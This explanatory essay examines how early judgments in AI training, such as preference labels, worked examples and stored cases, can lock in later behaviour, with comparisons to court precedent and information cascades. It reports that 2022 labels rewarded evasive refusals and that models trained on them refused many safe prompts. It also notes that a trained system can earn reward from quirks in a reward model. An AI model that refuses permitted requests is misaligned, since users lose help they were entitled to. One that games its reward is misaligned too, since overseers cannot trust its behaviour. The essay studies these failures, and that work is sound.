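# How Early Judgments Become Locked In When AI Behavior Is Guided by Cases and Examples

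## What is case-based guidance for AI, and what does it mean for an early judgment to be locked in?

Case-based guidance steers an AI system with judgments about particular situations, usually alongside general rules. A rule might prohibit a chatbot from helping with crimes. A case consists of one request, one or more possible replies, and a verdict on them. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use both. Where courts follow precedent, a mistaken early ruling can shape later rulings for decades, and a mistaken early judgment about how an AI should behave might have a similar lasting effect on later judgments. Little research tests this possibility as a whole, so most of the evidence comes from studies of its parts.

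One such judgment dates from 2022. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had crowdworkers try to provoke a model into harmful replies. The model offered two replies at a time, the worker marked the more harmful one, and the other counted as the better reply. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) acknowledges that a model could therefore score very well with something like "I can't answer that". Early in the project, many of the resulting models gave the same exaggerated answer to every remotely sensitive question and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Eight months later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, also at Anthropic, called the evasiveness a problem in *Constitutional AI* (2022) and traced it to the crowdworkers' having rewarded it. They told the workers who compared their new models to prefer the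 less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

The old labels were public, though, and other people kept using them. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) counted more than 1,000 citations of the dataset and more than 200 models trained on it. They then read 4,200 of the roughly 42,000 conversations in which workers had picked one reply as the less harmful. Only 11.8 percent of the picked replies were acceptable, meaning the model refused on safety grounds or explained what was wrong with the request. In 44.5 percent, the model failed to perform, for example by repeating the query or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful, and workers had picked them only because the alternative was worse.

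To see what a model learns from such labels, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models on the helpfulness portion alone, which makes up about 73 percent of the data, and again on the whole dataset. The models trained on the whole dataset refused far more unsafe prompts, as intended (44 to 63 percent, against 1.4 percent or less for those trained on helpfulness alone). They also refused 16 to 34 percent of safe prompts, against about 0.1 percent. The researchers chose older models without extensive safety training so that they could attribute the change to the data. The experiment shows that these labels can teach a model the habit of refusing safe prompts, but not how many of the 200 models have that habit.

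### Four channels

Judgments like these reach later behavior by at least four routes, and a developer may use all of them at once.

A developer can store cases and look them up when a new request arrives. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed building such a collection from the judgments of domain experts, the public and language models, as a complement to written principles. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, set out a procedure for retrieving past cases, selecting the ones that apply, and constructing the new judgment from them. The old case then serves as a precedent, a past decision that gives a reason for deciding a similar new case the same way. If the stored verdict is wrong, a person can at least find and read it in the record, but every new request that resembles the old case closely enough will retrieve it again.

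Worked examples appear in a model specification, which is a developer's written account of how its models should behave. Each example pairs a sample prompt with a reply marked as right, and often another marked as wrong. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, compares its specification to case law. An example can settle questions that the general wording leaves open, such as how much benefit of the doubt a user gets, and it may also settle some that its writer never meant to decide. Developers present these documents as provisional. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from Forethought, a research group concerned with advanced AI, notes that OpenAI wants its specification to apply zero to three months ahead and that Anthropic expects its own document to change in important ways. The essay also considers what happens if the behavior carries over into later models anyway.

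The evasive replies of 2022 spread through preference labels. A preference label is a record that a person or a model judged one response better than another. The developer trains a reward model on the whole collection of labels, and the reward model then scores the AI system's new responses. Nobody looks up an individual label again. Bai and colleagues point out that these collections typically contain tens of thousands of labels and often stay private. They add that even a public collection reveals little about the training objective, because no one can feasibly summarize the combined effect of so much information.

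Later models also train on text that earlier models wrote. In one version that Forethought describes, which is probably common, a company runs its current model on problems with checkable answers, keeps the answers or reasoning from successful attempts, and adds them to the next model's training data. The company picks this text because it solved the problem, but the text may also pass on the older model's attitudes. Web pages about AI systems could have a similar effect without anyone planning it. Forethought thinks behavior plausibly passes down in both ways but finds it hard to say how much.

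These routes overlap in practice. In Anthropic's 2022 project, models wrote the replies that the crowdworkers compared. For the next stage of training, the researchers also prompted a language model with about ten good human queries and had it write more, which added 369,000 prompts to the 137,000 from the existing dataset.

### How training turns judgments into behavior

All of this training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what text it produces. Pretraining adjusts them so that the model better predicts each next piece of text in a huge general collection. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay that compares AI models with judges, gives the example of "Once upon a", which a model will probably complete with "time". Pretraining gives the model broad abilities but does little to settle how it should treat a person who asks for something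 dangerous.

Developers address that with fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on prompts paired with the replies they want, adjusting its weights to make those replies more probable. Each pair amounts to a judgment that the reply is the right one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, works with scores. People compare pairs of replies, and the developer trains the reward model (Anthropic's papers use the term "preference model") to score the preferred reply higher. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

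P(A > B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point about 73 percent, and a lead of two points about 88 percent. The AI system then answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training adjusts the weights to favor answers that score well. A penalty discourages the system from moving too far from its starting point. In the 2022 project, the penalty was 0.001 times a measure of drift that typically stayed below 100, so it was usually less than a tenth of a point and would have done little to restrain the system.

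No person needs to read the answers at this stage, so the system can earn reward from any quirk the reward model learned from its labels. Anthropic also repeated the cycle. Workers compared new replies from the newly trained system, and the researchers mixed the new labels with the existing ones before training the next reward model. The old labels stayed in the pool but made up a smaller share of it.

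With AI feedback, a model judges the answers. In the method that Bai and colleagues devised, humans contribute only about ten written principles and a few examples to the training for harmlessness. The model first answers a provocative request, criticizes its answer in light of a principle, and rewrites it. In their example, a user wants to hack into a neighbor's wifi. The first answer recommends an app, the critique objects that this invades the neighbor's privacy, and the revision advises against the plan. The researchers fine-tune the model on the revised answers. The model then produces pairs of answers, and a model picks the better one in each pair according to a principle. These choices serve as preference labels, and the rest of the training proceeds as in RLHF. Humans still provide the labels for helpfulness. A badly worded principle can affect every label based on it, but a developer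 can read ten principles in a few minutes.

Finally, distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher may be a larger model, an earlier version or another company's product.

### What two court rulings show

Caputo sees judges and AI models as close analogues, with training data in the place of precedent. In American law, a binding precedent decides the outcome once a judge finds that it applies, even if the judge disagrees with it. A judge can avoid a precedent by distinguishing it, which means declining to apply it because the new case differs in a way that matters. A court with the authority to do so can also overrule a precedent, declaring it wrong so that it no longer guides new cases.

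In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that required separate railway coaches for black and white passengers, and with it the doctrine of "separate but equal". The Court mentioned public schools only in passing, as part of its argument that segregation was reasonable, yet later courts treated *Plessy* as authority for segregated schools. Chief Justice Earl Warren reviewed the later cases in *Brown v. Board of Education*, whose text appears in the National Archives' *Brown v. Board of Education (1954)*. Six Supreme Court cases had involved the doctrine in public education, and the Court had not re-examined it in any of them. In two, nobody challenged the doctrine itself. In the other four, all about graduate education, the Court found that black students were getting less than white students, so it could rule for them without reconsidering *Plessy*. Even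 the federal court in Kansas that heard *Brown* found that segregation harmed black children but still felt compelled to rule against them.

Much depended on the "separate but equal" doctrine by the time the Supreme Court heard the school cases again in 1953. John W. Davis argued for South Carolina that controlling precedents ruled out ending school segregation. According to the National Park Service's *Briggs and Davis Reargument Transcript*, he also listed states that had set up or kept separate schools in the 1860s, as evidence of how the states had understood the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. His list also shows that many of these school systems were older than *Plessy*, which gave them legal cover but did not create them. When the Court overruled the doctrine for schools in 1954, it put off the question of remedies, citing the variety of local conditions. A year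 later it told the states to begin desegregating "with all deliberate speed", and considerable resistance followed.

The Supreme Court took longer to disown *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). In 1943 it had unanimously upheld a wartime curfew for people of Japanese descent, in *Hirabayashi v. United States*. The next year, citing the principles of that decision, it upheld their exclusion from the West Coast. In a dissent quoted in *Is Korematsu Good Law?* (Greene, 2019), Justice Robert Jackson warned that once a court approves such an incident, it becomes doctrine and acquires "a generative power of its own". *Supreme Court Errors That Persist* (Fisher, 2023) describes how opinion then changed. Legal scholars attacked both rulings in 1945. President Ford apologized in 1976, a federal court vacated Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1984, and Congress apologized by statute in 1988. In 2011 the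 Justice Department admitted that its lawyer had withheld evidence from the Court in the 1940s. The Court did not call *Korematsu* "gravely wrong the day it was decided" until 2018, in a case about a travel ban, and it did not mention *Hirabayashi*.

Greene doubts that even this remark accomplished much. It was not necessary to the 2018 decision, and the justices never specified which of *Korematsu*'s propositions they were rejecting. The formal repudiation came seventy-four years after the ruling, when presidents, legislators and scholars had already rejected it, and it was only partial.

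Precedents do not always last like this. Fisher also recounts that the Court upheld compulsory flag salutes in schools by eight votes to one in 1940. Two years later, three justices from that majority announced that they had been wrong, and in 1943 the Court reversed itself. So an early error can be corrected within three years if enough of the people who can correct it change their minds or leave.

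### Lock-in, slips and wrong standards

An early judgment is locked in when it keeps steering behavior after those entitled to revise it would reject it, and when it has become hard to remove. A judgment that its owner rejects and deletes the same afternoon was an error, but it was not locked in. Persistence alone is not lock-in either, because many early judgments persist because they were good, and those should not be easy to dislodge. Forethought gives the example of political impartiality. If the public knows that AI models do not favor a party or a company's chief executive, a firm or government that demands a biased model has to break visibly with an accepted standard. Resistance to change can therefore protect good judgments as well as mistakes.

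The word "would" in the definition covers mistakes that nobody has noticed. Forethought worries especially about defaults so entrenched that they are hard to undo, or even to recognize as things that could have been different. Something similar may have happened with the 2022 labels. The paper that introduced them attributed the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness partly to how Anthropic had collected its data. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers that cite it, and half described the tension as a trade-off that comes with safety. It is less clear whether this is full lock-in. Anthropic changed course within the year, and the others can stop using the dataset, although a model already trained on it needs further training.

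Mistaken judgments come in two kinds that call for different remedies. A slip is a judgment that breaks the judge's own standard. Anthropic ran into slips when it asked workers to pick the least harmful reply while also trying to provoke the model into harmful behavior. Some workers found the combination confusing, which often led to errors in the data. A wrong standard is a mistaken rule or attitude that judges apply faithfully, such as the preference for evasive replies. Workers who marked the more harmful reply were following their instructions, which gave them no reason to mark down an empty refusal.

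Extra careful labels tend to outweigh slips, at least when the slips fall in both directions. Slips caused by confusing instructions may lean one way. Extra labels from people who share a wrong standard make matters worse, because the labels agree with one another and the reward model becomes more confident in the mistake. Checking whether judges agree will reveal slips but not a wrong standard the judges share.

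Anyone who knows a judge's standard can identify a slip, but calling the standard itself wrong requires another standard and some authority to impose it. The 2022 case is less clear-cut than it looks. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that always engages and explains its refusals, though they granted in a footnote that evasiveness could be a virtue in some contexts. Two years later, Chehbouni and colleagues counted a refusal on safety grounds as acceptable even without an explanation. A curt "I can't help with that" would fail the first standard and pass the second.

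The public might not side with the developer either. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compared a model trained on principles that drew on public input with one trained on a standard set. The model trained with public input more often gave substantive answers to controversial questions that evidence can settle, and more often declined to answer political ones. Two of the researchers wrote prompts to bring out such differences, so the comparison cannot show how often the models differ in ordinary use. It does show that a reply can be right under one set of principles and wrong under another.

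In practice the developer has the authority, because it writes the specification and controls the training. Bai and colleagues admitted that they had chosen their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. Lock-in will be clearest when the developer itself rejects the early judgment. If only outsiders reject it, the dispute is mainly about who gets to decide, and calling the judgment "locked in" sides with the outsiders.

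### Where the comparison with courts fails

A judge who decides a case gives reasons, and as Caputo observes, those reasons inform the people who later use the case as precedent. A later judge can see which facts mattered and so can distinguish the case from a new one. A training example, by contrast, slightly adjusts the model's weights along with thousands of other examples, changing the model's tendencies without recording why. Bai and colleagues had their models write out reasoning before choosing between replies, and a person can inspect that reasoning, but the finished model does not refer back to it when answering a user.

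Model behavior also usually lacks a trail of citations. The *Korematsu* opinion cited *Hirabayashi*, so anyone could see the precedent it relied on and challenge it. When a model refuses a harmless request, nothing in the reply identifies the labels responsible. Chehbouni and colleagues had to train models with and without the suspect data to establish the link. The stored-case channel is the exception, since a system that retrieves precedents can list them. The analogy with courts fits that channel best and predecessor outputs worst, because the original judgment behind those outputs may not exist as a separate item anywhere.

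Training examples also lack the binding force of precedent. A single label doesn't determine an outcome, and enough contrary labels can outweigh it. A developer can delete data, write new examples or retrain whenever it chooses to pay for it, while a court must wait for a suitable case. One explanation for why *Korematsu* stood so long is that no case gave the justices a good opportunity to overrule it. However, a developer can change only its own copies. Anthropic could stop using its 2022 labels, but it could not remove their influence from models that other people had already trained on them.

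## Why can a few early errors settle a long run of later decisions?

Later judges can outweigh a mistaken label by supplying enough contrary ones, but they may not do so, even if they are careful and feel no pressure to conform. A judge who can see earlier decisions has good reason to give them some weight. Once two earlier judges agree, it may be sensible to copy them, even if the judge reads the case differently. Economists call the resulting run of copied decisions an information cascade.

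### How a cascade forms

The standard model comes from Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Their examples include journal referees who learn that another journal has already rejected a paper. The model also applies if judges decide, one after another, whether a chatbot should answer or refuse a borderline request. One option is right, and at the start both are equally likely. Each judge studies the case and forms a private impression, which is right with probability p, independently of the other judges' impressions. Each judge sees the earlier judges' decisions but not their impressions, and gains nothing by agreeing with them.

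Suppose p, the chance that a judge's impression is right, is 0.7. The first judge has nothing else to go on, so they follow their impression and are right 70 percent of the time. The second judge can work out the first judge's impression from the decision, and decides the same way if their own impression matches it. If the two impressions conflict, they cancel out, and the second judge tosses a coin.

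Both judges can end up right in two ways. Either both impressions are right (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), or only the first is right and the coin favors the first judge (0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.105). The total probability is 0.595, or p(1+p)/2 in general. By the same reasoning, the probability that both are wrong is 0.195, or (1−p)(2−p)/2. The judges disagree in the remaining 0.21 of cases.

If the first two judges disagree, their decisions cancel out and the process starts again with the third judge. If they agree, the third judge can be about 75 percent confident that they are right, because agreement on the right option is about three times as likely as agreement on the wrong one (0.595 against 0.195). If the third judge's own impression points the other way, that confidence falls to about 57 percent, which still favors copying. The fourth judge knows that the third would have copied either way, so learns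 nothing from the third decision and copies too, as does every judge after that.

Each further pair of judges multiplies the chance that no cascade has started by 0.21, so after ten judges that chance is about 0.04 percent. A wrong cascade therefore eventually forms in 0.195/(0.195 + 0.595) of runs, or about 25 percent. The hundredth judge is right about 75 percent of the time, only slightly more often than the first. If 101 judges instead wrote down their impressions and went with the majority, they would be wrong in fewer than one run in 50,000.

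More accurate judges start fewer wrong cascades, but the improvement over a single judge stays small:

| Accuracy of each judge | Correct cascade after two judges | Wrong cascade after two judges | No cascade after two judges | Wrong cascade eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 28% | 24% | 37% |
| 70% | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21% | 25% |
| 80% | 72% | 12% | 16% | 14% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 5.5% | 9% | 6% |

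A slightly more accurate first judge can make later decisions less accurate. If the first judge is right 71 percent of the time and everyone else 70 percent, the second judge defers to the first even when their impressions conflict, and so does everyone after that. All of them are therefore wrong whenever the first judge is, which is 29 percent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone from the third judge on would do better if the first were slightly less accurate than the rest, because the second judge would then decide independently. If a developer asks its most respected expert to rule first and shows that ruling to the others, their rulings may just repeat the expert's.

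People do sometimes copy earlier mistakes. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a field experiment in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices over their own information. It also cites research on patients who turned down good kidneys for transplant because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so.

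### What breaks a cascade

Cascades in this model are fragile because even the hundredth judge knows that only the first two decisions carried any information, and is only about 75 percent confident in them. A judge whose own impressions are right more often than that would go against the run when those impressions disagreed with it, and later judges who knew how accurate that judge was could learn from the decision.

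Public evidence can also break a cascade, even if it is slightly weaker than one judge's impression. If it points against the run, the next judge has reason to consult a private impression again, and decisions become informative. For judges who are right 75 percent of the time, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that the thousandth judge is in a correct cascade 81 percent of the time if no public evidence appears. If evidence as reliable as one judge's impression appears on average once per thousand decisions, this rises to 86 percent, and if it appears ten times, to 98 percent. Noisy evidence released before anyone has decided can leave some judges worse off because it makes the early decisions less informative, but further evidence released after a cascade has started only helps.

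A pure cascade is therefore not locked in. Its judges would change course as soon as they learned of the mistake, provided they understood how little evidence they were copying. Someone who mistakes a hundred copied decisions for a hundred independent opinions will be almost certain of the answer, and one contrary report will not change their mind.

The model also depends on judges seeing only one another's decisions. If they could see the impressions behind those decisions, a long enough series of contrary ones would reverse the run. It matters too that judges have only two options. In a footnote, Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result that behavior generally converges on the right choice when people can choose from a continuous range. A stored verdict of "60 percent in favor of refusing" would preserve how close the judge thought the case was, which is lost when the verdict is just "refuse".

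The comparison with 101 pooled impressions assumes that the judges err independently. Slips may be nearly independent, but judges who share a wrong standard err together, and pooling their impressions would not help. The crowdworkers who rewarded evasive replies in 2022 all worked from the same instructions, so they did not need to copy one another to err together. Labelers who never see one another's choices cannot form a cascade. The conditions for a cascade are more nearly met when a model reads stored verdicts before adding its own, or when an AI agent consults a memory of its past decisions.

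### Courts that follow one another

Judges in the same legal system see one another's decisions, and legal scholars have applied the cascade idea to them. Most federal appeals in the United States go to one of twelve regional courts, whose rulings do not bind one another. Daughety and Reinganum (1999), in *Stampede to Judgment*, modeled appeals courts that each have some private information about how the Supreme Court would read the law and can see one another's rulings. In their model, as rulings accumulate, later courts rely more on them and less on their own information.

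Daughety and Reinganum cite a law whose basic provision six circuits had found constitutional before the Supreme Court struck it down. The example fits a cascade, but the six courts could also have reached the same view independently. Their point about correction holds either way. The Supreme Court rarely reviews a question on which the appeals courts agree, so it may never review a mistake they all share. Copying makes review less likely because it reduces the disagreement that prompts it.

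Written opinions should protect courts against cascades because they explain the decision, which reveals something close to the judge's private impression. They lose that benefit if later judges read only the outcome. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Should Avoid Herd Mentality and a Default to Precedent*, an opinion piece about insurance disputes, criticizes courts for joining the early rulings by citing their number rather than their reasoning. One court that disagreed drew criticism merely for being alone. The piece argues for one side of the dispute, so it is better evidence of this habit than of errors in the early rulings.

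Judges may also copy earlier decisions for reasons the cascade model leaves out. According to *Precedent as Permission*, a law review article, following an earlier case saves a judge work, usually leads to a fairly good answer, and helps the judge resist political pressure. Judges could therefore converge on the same answer even if precedent did not constrain them.

Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* uses a broader idea. A process is path-dependent if its outcome depends on the route taken to it as well as on the merits of the options. Hathaway finds three forms of this in the common law, which judges build up case by case. Under "increasing returns", each decision makes another of the same kind more likely. Under "evolutionary" path dependence, the law changes in bursts, and its history limits where each burst can lead. Under "sequencing", the order in which alternatives come up affects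 which one is chosen. The wartime cases from the previous section may be an example of sequencing. If the exclusion order had reached the Supreme Court before the curfew, the Court would have had no curfew ruling to build on, though it might have reached the same result.

Hathaway concludes that courts should consider relaxing their adherence to precedent where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful. *The Path Dependence of the Law* (2009) adds that precedent limits how far judges can adjust to new conditions and arguably also discourages them from noticing that conditions have changed, since a judge who cannot act on new evidence has less reason to look for it.

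However, more precedents do not always constrain judges more. Lindquist and Cross (2005) tested the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory that judges are like authors taking turns to write a novel, each more constrained than the last by the chapters already written. They found some support for it, but as the number of earlier decisions grew further, precedent played a smaller role and judges appeared freer to follow their ideological preferences. This may be because a large body of precedent contains something for each side to cite. If so, an early error has the most influence while it is one of only a few decisions on its question.

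### What binding precedent adds

A judge in a cascade copies earlier decisions because they outweigh the judge's own evidence. With better evidence, that judge could decide differently, but a lower court would still have to follow a binding precedent.

Capps (2026), in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, argues that the obligation extends further, to questions that the earlier court never decided. On this view the judge must treat the precedent's central proposition as certainly true and adjust other beliefs to fit, for the purpose of deciding the case. Capps illustrates this with *Bivens* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that people could sue over unconstitutional searches under the Fourth Amendment, though its text mentions no such right to sue. Imagine a trial judge who doubts that any amendment in the Bill of Rights contains such a right but thinks that if one does, the others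 probably do too. A plaintiff is suing under the Third Amendment, which restricts the quartering of soldiers in private homes. Before *Bivens*, the judge gives the following probabilities:

- 10 percent that both amendments contain a right to sue
- 5 percent that only the Fourth does
- 5 percent that only the Third does
- 80 percent that neither does

The judge therefore puts the chance of a Third Amendment right at 15 percent and would dismiss the case. After *Bivens*, the judge must discard every possibility in which the Fourth Amendment contains no such right. Only the 10 percent and 5 percent possibilities remain, a ratio of two to one, so the chance of a Third Amendment right rises to 67 percent and the case must go ahead. Capps calculates that if the judge only had to treat the *Bivens* holding as more likely than not, the chance would be about 41 percent and the judge would still dismiss.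 But Capps doubts that precedent works that way. So one wrong ruling can lead judges who reason correctly from it to make wrong rulings on neighboring questions, even if they don't believe the first ruling was right.

Later rulings can reverse the effect without overruling anything. In 2022 the Supreme Court held in *Egbert v. Boule* that the First Amendment contains no right to sue for retaliation. Capps's imaginary judge must now accept both holdings, and the chance of a Third Amendment right falls from 67 to 20 percent. The Supreme Court can also overrule *Bivens*, which the trial judge cannot do.

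Binding precedent also has benefits. It makes the law predictable, restrains judges with eccentric views, and gives judges more reason to investigate before ruling, since they know the ruling will last. Bound judges can also still say what they think, as the Kansas court did in *Brown*. The closest equivalent in AI would be a system instructed to apply a stored verdict whenever it finds a match, with no way to record an objection.

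### The Lock-in Hypothesis

In the cascade model, each judge decides once, but a chatbot and its users influence each other repeatedly. The company trains new versions partly on what people say and prefer, and people change their views partly in response to the chatbot. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop. It uses "lock-in" for a belief that becomes dominant and persistent in a whole population, which is broader than a developer's early judgment that keeps its influence after being rejected, but the same mechanism could apply to both.

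The model has N agents, one AI and N−1 people, who try to estimate the same unknown number. Each person regularly takes a new noisy measurement. In every round, the AI combines everyone's current estimates and sends back the result, which each person combines with their own measurements. The trust matrix, W, lists the weight each agent gives to every other agent's estimate. A weight of 0 means the agent ignores the other's estimate, 1 means it trusts that estimate as much as its own, and anything above 1 means it trusts that estimate more. The AI gives each person a weight of λ₁, each person gives the AI a weight of λ₂, and people do not talk to one another.

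If q is the list of the agents' levels of confidence and p the list of how much evidence each has gathered directly, confidence grows by the rule

q(next round) = p(next round) + W × q(this round)

Early errors can settle later decisions through double counting. A user tells a chatbot an opinion, the company trains the chatbot on it, and the chatbot repeats it. The user mistakes the reply for independent support and becomes more confident, and the next round of training picks up the stronger opinion.

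If each of the N−1 people holds one unit of confidence and the AI gives each person weight λ₁, the AI ends up with (N−1)λ₁ units. Each person then takes in a fraction λ₂ of that, so each unit comes back as (N−1)λ₁λ₂ units. If this number is above 1, the recirculated confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount per round, so early evidence keeps its influence and later evidence hardly counts. If it is below 1, the recirculated confidence fades and the measurements dominate.

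Qiu and colleagues prove a general version for any pattern of trust. The outcome depends on the spectral radius of W, the size of its largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which each round multiplies confidence in the long run. If it is below 1, every agent converges on the truth, and if it is above 1, at least one agent has zero probability of doing so. For one AI and many people, the spectral radius is the square root of (N−1)λ₁λ₂, because a trip around the loop takes two steps, so the threshold is (N−1)λ₁λ₂ = 1. In numerical runs, the group's estimates converged on the true value when this product was 0.9, but all fifteen runs settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

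With a hundred people and one AI, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough for the loop to take hold. Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition, but that holds only if trust does not shrink as the group grows, and they acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to scale it down. If the AI counts its hundred users together as one ordinary source, its trust in each user, λ₁, is 0.01, and each person would have to trust the AI more than themselves for the loop to take hold. The theorem also doesn't establish how far from the truth the group ends up. The early measurements that keep circulating come from many people, and if their errors are independent, they partly cancel out. The group may then settle on an estimate that is only slightly wrong, but hold it with unjustified confidence and be unable to improve it. The errors would not cancel out if most people started with the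 same wrong standard.

### Evidence for the loop

To study the process in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In every round, these agents consulted an "authority" they took for an expert, which was actually the same model drawing its opinions from a summary of theirs. On all four topics, the group's views converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. The group began evenly divided on whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's decision not to retire would define her legacy, with an average near 0.5, and ended up around 0.9.

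The simulation shows that such a loop can eliminate disagreement. It is weaker evidence about people, because the agents were told how far to trust the authority and received no new outside evidence. One model also played every part, so its own biases may have caused some of the convergence. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to supply new evidence alongside the authority's advice, since a belief is locked in only if people fail to absorb such evidence.

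They also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be in the tree. Their main analysis covered the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

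If the loop narrows what people think about, diversity should fall over time. It fell among users of GPT-4, but diversity on the value-related concepts rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo. Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the trend turned downward when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On the main measure, it did at all three switches in the data. For the last GPT-3.5-turbo update, however, four of the five other measures showed no significant drop. They then followed the most active 1 percent of users individually. Diversity fell with each update on all six measures, but the drop was significant on only two, and the main measure narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

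Qiu and colleagues call these results early-stage evidence and say they do not know why diversity drops when a new version arrives. Any change in the new version could be responsible, including one unrelated to learning users' opinions. Less variety in the subjects people raise also does not show that anyone came to believe something false. A company with its own chatbot could settle much of this by randomly assigning users to different versions.

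Qiu and colleagues point out that models can acquire abilities from sources other than human opinion and that people can check facts for themselves, both of which counteract the loop. Lower trust also helps, and because the threshold is sharp, a small reduction can be enough. With a hundred people and trust of 0.11 in both directions, the product is 1.21 and early errors persist. If people cut their trust in the AI to 0.08, the product falls to 0.88 and the group converges on the truth.

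These checks work best when someone can verify the answer. A computer program passes or fails its tests regardless of what its users believe. No such test can show whether a chatbot should answer a worried parent's question about drug doses. The closest substitute is how the people affected react, and some of them will have formed their expectations by using chatbots.

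## How does a stored case steer later answers, and what happens when it is wrong?

Stored cases are the easiest of the four channels to study because the old verdict and the new answer can both be recorded. Researchers have mostly studied the parts of the process separately: how to collect the cases, how closely new decisions should follow them, and what happens when AI agents reuse their own past work, including its mistakes.

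### Building a case repository

*Case Repositories* describes how to build such a collection, using legal advice as the example. Feng and colleagues gathered 33 seed cases, which are questions someone might ask a chatbot. Many came from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that shows ads and sells its users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should include.

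In August 2023, the researchers held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, including lawyers from the US and the UK and two American law students. The experts compared five types of reply to each question: a warning that it may violate the content policy, a refusal with advice to see a professional, a general answer, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. They discussed which types would suit a member of the public and which facts affected their choice. The researchers call these facts "key dimensions". For the game company, they included where it operates, what data it collects, whether minors play its games, and whether its advertisers also collect data.

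GPT-4 then wrote variants of the seed cases by changing one dimension at a time. In variants of the game case, the advertisers collect no data, collect it and keep it to themselves, or collect it and share it with the company. In the last step, members of the public rate every type of reply to every case from 1 to 5, for how appropriate it is and how likely it is to harm them or other people who ask the same question. They can also edit variants that make no sense.

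An early choice at any of these steps can affect every later answer. The seeds determine which situations the repository covers, and people who post on a legal forum may have different problems from people who don't. The five types of reply were based on how OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually replied, so the raters cannot choose a kind of reply that those models rarely gave.

The dimensions probably matter most, since GPT-4 varies only what the experts mentioned. If nobody in the workshop had thought of children, the repository would contain no pair of cases that differed only in whether children play the game, and the verdicts would not show that this mattered. GPT-4 can also change a case in ways nobody intended. The owner in the seed case asked an open question about legal strategy, while all three variants ask specifically about privacy law, advertising rules and user consent.

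Using public ratings also involves choosing which cases to keep. Feng and colleagues suspect that cases on which people take no firm stance make weak precedents, but leaving them out would mean the repository has the fewest cases where a model most needs guidance.

The researchers plan to keep adding cases to the repository whenever a new question has no close precedent. But they also designed it to work with any language model, so a wrong verdict could outlast the model that first used it.

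### How many judgments are behind fifteen cases?

Suppose a system settles each new request by a majority vote of the 15 most similar stored cases, the same answer is right for all of them, and each judgment has a 70 percent chance of being right. If people judged the 15 cases independently, the majority would be wrong only when at least eight judgments were wrong, which happens about 5 percent of the time.

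Now suppose that all 15 cases are variants of one seed, and that the developer saved money by copying the seed's verdict to each variant. The 15 votes then contain one judgment, and the majority is wrong 30 percent of the time. Most repositories would probably fall somewhere in between, with several seeds behind each group of neighbors:

| Separate judgments behind the 15 cases | Majority wrong if each judgment is 60% accurate | 70% accurate | 80% accurate |
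|---|---|---|---|
| 1, copied to all 15 | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| 3, each copied to 5 cases | 35% | 22% | 10% |
| 5, each copied to 3 cases | 32% | 16% | 6% |
| 15 | 21% | 5% | 0.4% |

Copying also hides how hard a case is. Fifteen independent judges who are each right 70 percent of the time would typically split about ten to five, and that disagreement might prompt someone to review the case. Copied verdicts are unanimous whether they are right or wrong. This resembles an information cascade, in which people infer from earlier choices that they should make the same one, but copying doesn't require that inference.

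Feng and colleagues guard against this problem by having the public judge the variants afresh. This also preserves the point of making variants, since the right reply may change when the players are children. But fresh judgments do not protect against a wrong standard that the raters share, such as a belief that a chatbot should never discuss legal strategy.

### Letting precedents decide

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) tests a procedure that uses stored cases directly to make two kinds of decision. The first is whether to keep or remove a comment on a Reddit forum, where the right answer is what the forum's moderators did. The second is how toxic a social media post is on a scale from 1 to 5, where the right answer is the average rating from a particular group, such as people who have been targets of toxic posts.

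The system converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then retrieves the 15 past cases closest to the new one. A judge, either a person or OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, either marks each one as a precedent or distinguishes it as a case that does not apply. The system adopts the most common verdict among the precedents. If there is a tie, it uses the verdict of the precedent closest to the new case.

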